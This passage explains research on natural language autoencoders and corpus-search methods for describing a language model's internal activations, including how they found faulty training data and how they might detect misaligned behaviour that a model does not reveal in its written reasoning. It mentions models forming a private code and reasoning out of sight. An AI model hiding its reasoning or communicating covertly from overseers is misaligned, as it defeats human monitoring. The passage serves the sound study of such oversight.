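The formula doesn't require z to make sense to a person, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, written by Claude, and later penalized the describing model for drifting too far. They measured success by how much of the variation between vectors the rebuilt versions captured. Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Training on the summaries alone brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

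Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

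The descriptions can also contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. Such errors usually fit the text's general theme, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm important findings by other means.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared MAEM with a natural language autoencoder for the same model. The two were about equally good at revealing steering vectors. The autoencoder was better on 92 questions that depend on an unstated fact, such as which large mammal's name rhymes with "chair". Eight of its descriptions named the unstated fact for 81.5% of the questions, compared with 50% for eight texts from MAEM and 31.5% for eight corpus passages. The descriptions were about four times as long, but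 the autoencoder still led when the researchers cut them to 64 tokens.

MAEM's texts are supposed to be easier to verify because researchers can run them through the subject model to check that they activate the direction. But this check covers one token, not everything the text mentions. In one example, the question was about the capital of the largest island nation and did not name Indonesia, but seven of MAEM's eight texts did. The similarity to the original activation was highest at the word "at", where the text breaks off before giving the capital, and close to zero at "Indonesia". The score showed that MAEM had reproduced the end of the question, but a reader had to know the answer to recognize "Indonesia" as the useful part.

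Methods like these suit a change in what some researchers want from interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on explaining a network completely, by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

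Corpus search is well suited to describing all of a network's millions of components. But an investigation of one incident may involve only a few activation vectors from a particular conversation, and nobody will have prepared a page of examples for them.
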